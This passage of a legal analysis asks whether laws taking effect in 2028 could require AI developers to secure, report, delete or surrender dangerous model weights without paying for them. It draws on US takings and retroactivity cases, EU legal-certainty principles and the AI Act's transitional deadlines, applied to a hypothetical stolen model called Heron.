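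Legislatures can make it a crime to keep dangerous weights after a law takes effect. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had legally bought alcohol for his home before the state banned possession. The Supreme Court held that the law punished him for keeping the alcohol after the ban, not for buying it. For the same reason, a law would probably be valid if it gave developers 30 days to secure or surrender their weights and punished only those who still held them unlawfully afterwards.

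### Whether the government must pay for deleted weights

Samuels also lost his claim to recover the alcohol before the sheriff destroyed it. Heron's developer would have far more at stake. It would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Model weights probably count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, and unpublished weights are valuable largely because competitors don't have them.

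The government often doesn't have to pay when it destroys property to remove a danger. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to apple trees. The cedars were legal and harmless to their owners, but in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Supreme Court let the state protect the more valuable apple orchards without paying for the lost trees. In the Missouri waste case, the Eighth Circuit doubted that a cleanup was a taking, because it removed a public danger and restored value to the land.

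Newer cases involve products that were legal when people bought them. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's ban on devices that make guns fire faster, although the state paid them nothing. The court stressed that owners didn't have to hand the devices over to the state or anyone else.

Cases about seizure usually favour the owner. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it makes farmers give up part of their raisin crop to support prices. The owners lost in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), which arose after the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila as Japanese forces approached in 1941. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army used or destroyed, but the Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals, which the army had destroyed only to keep them from the enemy.

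An order to delete Heron's weights because the developer can't protect them resembles the order to cut down the cedars. An order to give a government laboratory a copy for testing probably wouldn't require payment either, if the laboratory kept it secret and the developer could continue using its own. But if the government took the weights to find flaws in foreign computer systems and made the developer delete every other copy, the developer would have a strong claim for compensation, because that would be much closer to taking the raisins.

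An isolation order carries less legal risk for the government because the developer keeps the weights. For restrictions on use, courts generally consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. A temporary order based on a serious danger should usually survive a challenge. The developer would have a stronger claim if the order lasted for years after the danger had ended.

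Deletion is harder to justify if the danger was never real. In 1891, Massachusetts's highest court decided a case in which officials had killed a horse because they believed it had glanders, a contagious disease. The horse was healthy, and the court held the officials personally liable because the law let them kill only infected animals. Officials today have much more protection from such claims, but the unfairness to the owner is the same. An AI law could order deletion on strong evidence and promise compensation if later tests on a sealed copy proved the finding wrong. The copy would have to stay offline in an approved vault, because keeping it anywhere else would recreate the risk that deletion was meant to remove.

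### The European principles and the 2027 deadline

Under the EU principle of legal certainty, people must be able to know the rules that apply to them. In *Racke* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice held that a measure normally can't take effect before it is published. An exception is possible if the measure's purpose requires it and the measure duly respects people's legitimate expectations. Separately, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans convicting people for conduct that wasn't a crime at the time.

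A new EU rule can normally apply immediately to the future effects of an existing situation, so a storage rule could cover Heron from the day the rule took effect. The developer could claim a legitimate expectation only if an authority had given it precise assurances. The AI Office's failure to object to a Model Report would almost certainly not be enough. The developer would have a better argument if the Commission had accepted its commitments and formally closed a case, though perhaps not after a new test had revealed a danger that neither side knew about.

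The EU court has also allowed uncompensated destruction. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), authorities had ordered Scottish fish farms to destroy their stocks because of infectious disease. The court held that the right to property didn't require compensation, partly because the measures were urgent and fish farming carries commercial risks. Frontier developers also take commercial risks, but replacing their best model is far harder than restocking a fish farm.

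The AI Act gives developers of older models more time than these principles require. Article 111(3), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them until August 2, 2027 to make models marketed before August 2, 2025 comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists the same deadline for these models. The Commission's guidelines don't require developers to retrain these models to correct past training when that is impossible.

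### Old models under lighter rules

Grandfathering means exempting existing products from a new law or giving them longer to comply. The EU AI Act gives models more time based on their release date, although a model's danger doesn't depend on when it was released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under precautionary safeguards in May 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. It would have had just as long if it had adopted no safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off and had to comply immediately.

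A security rule may also matter most for older models. Their developers designed the storage for weaker models, made more copies over time, and may no longer have staff who know where those copies are. At the hypothetical 10% yearly risk of theft, the chance of theft during a two-year delay is 19%. Even if a better test revealed the danger in the first month of the delay, the deadline would stay the same.

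Some exemptions never expire. *AI systems already placed on the market or put into service*, a guide to Article 111, explains that existing high-risk AI systems, such as certain hiring tools, generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An exemption like this can discourage improvements. American air pollution law once set strict standards for new coal plants but spared many old ones unless their owners substantially modified them, and some owners kept the old plants running for decades. A developer might likewise avoid a major safety update that would end its exemption.

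The case for some delay is still strong. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the 2027 deadline sensible because compliance takes significant time and effort. A developer may have to reconstruct records of training it never expected to document, and no developer can install SL4 hardware immediately. An impossible deadline would punish honest companies or push them to withdraw models that hospitals and other customers depend on.

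But these reasons apply much more to documentation, which might reasonably take two years, than to taking idle copies offline. As with security upgrades, each duty should have its own deadline. The grace period for security should also end as soon as the model is found to be above the threshold, much as the nuclear backfit rule requires no cost test when a change is needed for adequate protection.

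### What a 2028 law could require for Heron

The table applies American law to Heron. Thieves copied its weights in May 2027 and used them to shut down a hospital's network that August. The table also assumes that they use the same copy to attack a second hospital in March 2028.

| Rule that takes effect in January 2028 | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Secure the weights, restrict their use and report every copy | Prospective and valid |
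| Search old logs for thefts and warn likely victims | Prospective and valid, since the work happens in 2028 |
| Delete weights that the developer can't protect | Prospective, with a weak claim for payment if the danger is real |
| Surrender the weights for the government's own use | Prospective, but the government would probably have to pay |
| Pay for the second hospital's losses without proof of carelessness | Probably valid if the statute clearly covers earlier training and thefts |
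| Pay for the first hospital's losses without proof of carelessness | Open to a serious challenge, especially if the sum is very large |
| Pay punitive damages or fines for poor storage in 2027 | Open to a very serious challenge |
| Serve a prison sentence for unlicensed training in 2027 | Unconstitutional |

The two hospitals differ because the second attack happens after the law takes effect, when the developer has had some chance to warn people and buy insurance. The theft still happened earlier, so the developer could argue that the rule increases its liability for how it stored the weights in the past. Congress could answer most of that argument by expressly covering harm that occurs after January 1, 2028, regardless of when the developer trained the model or lost the weights. The first hospital can already bring a claim under ordinary negligence law.
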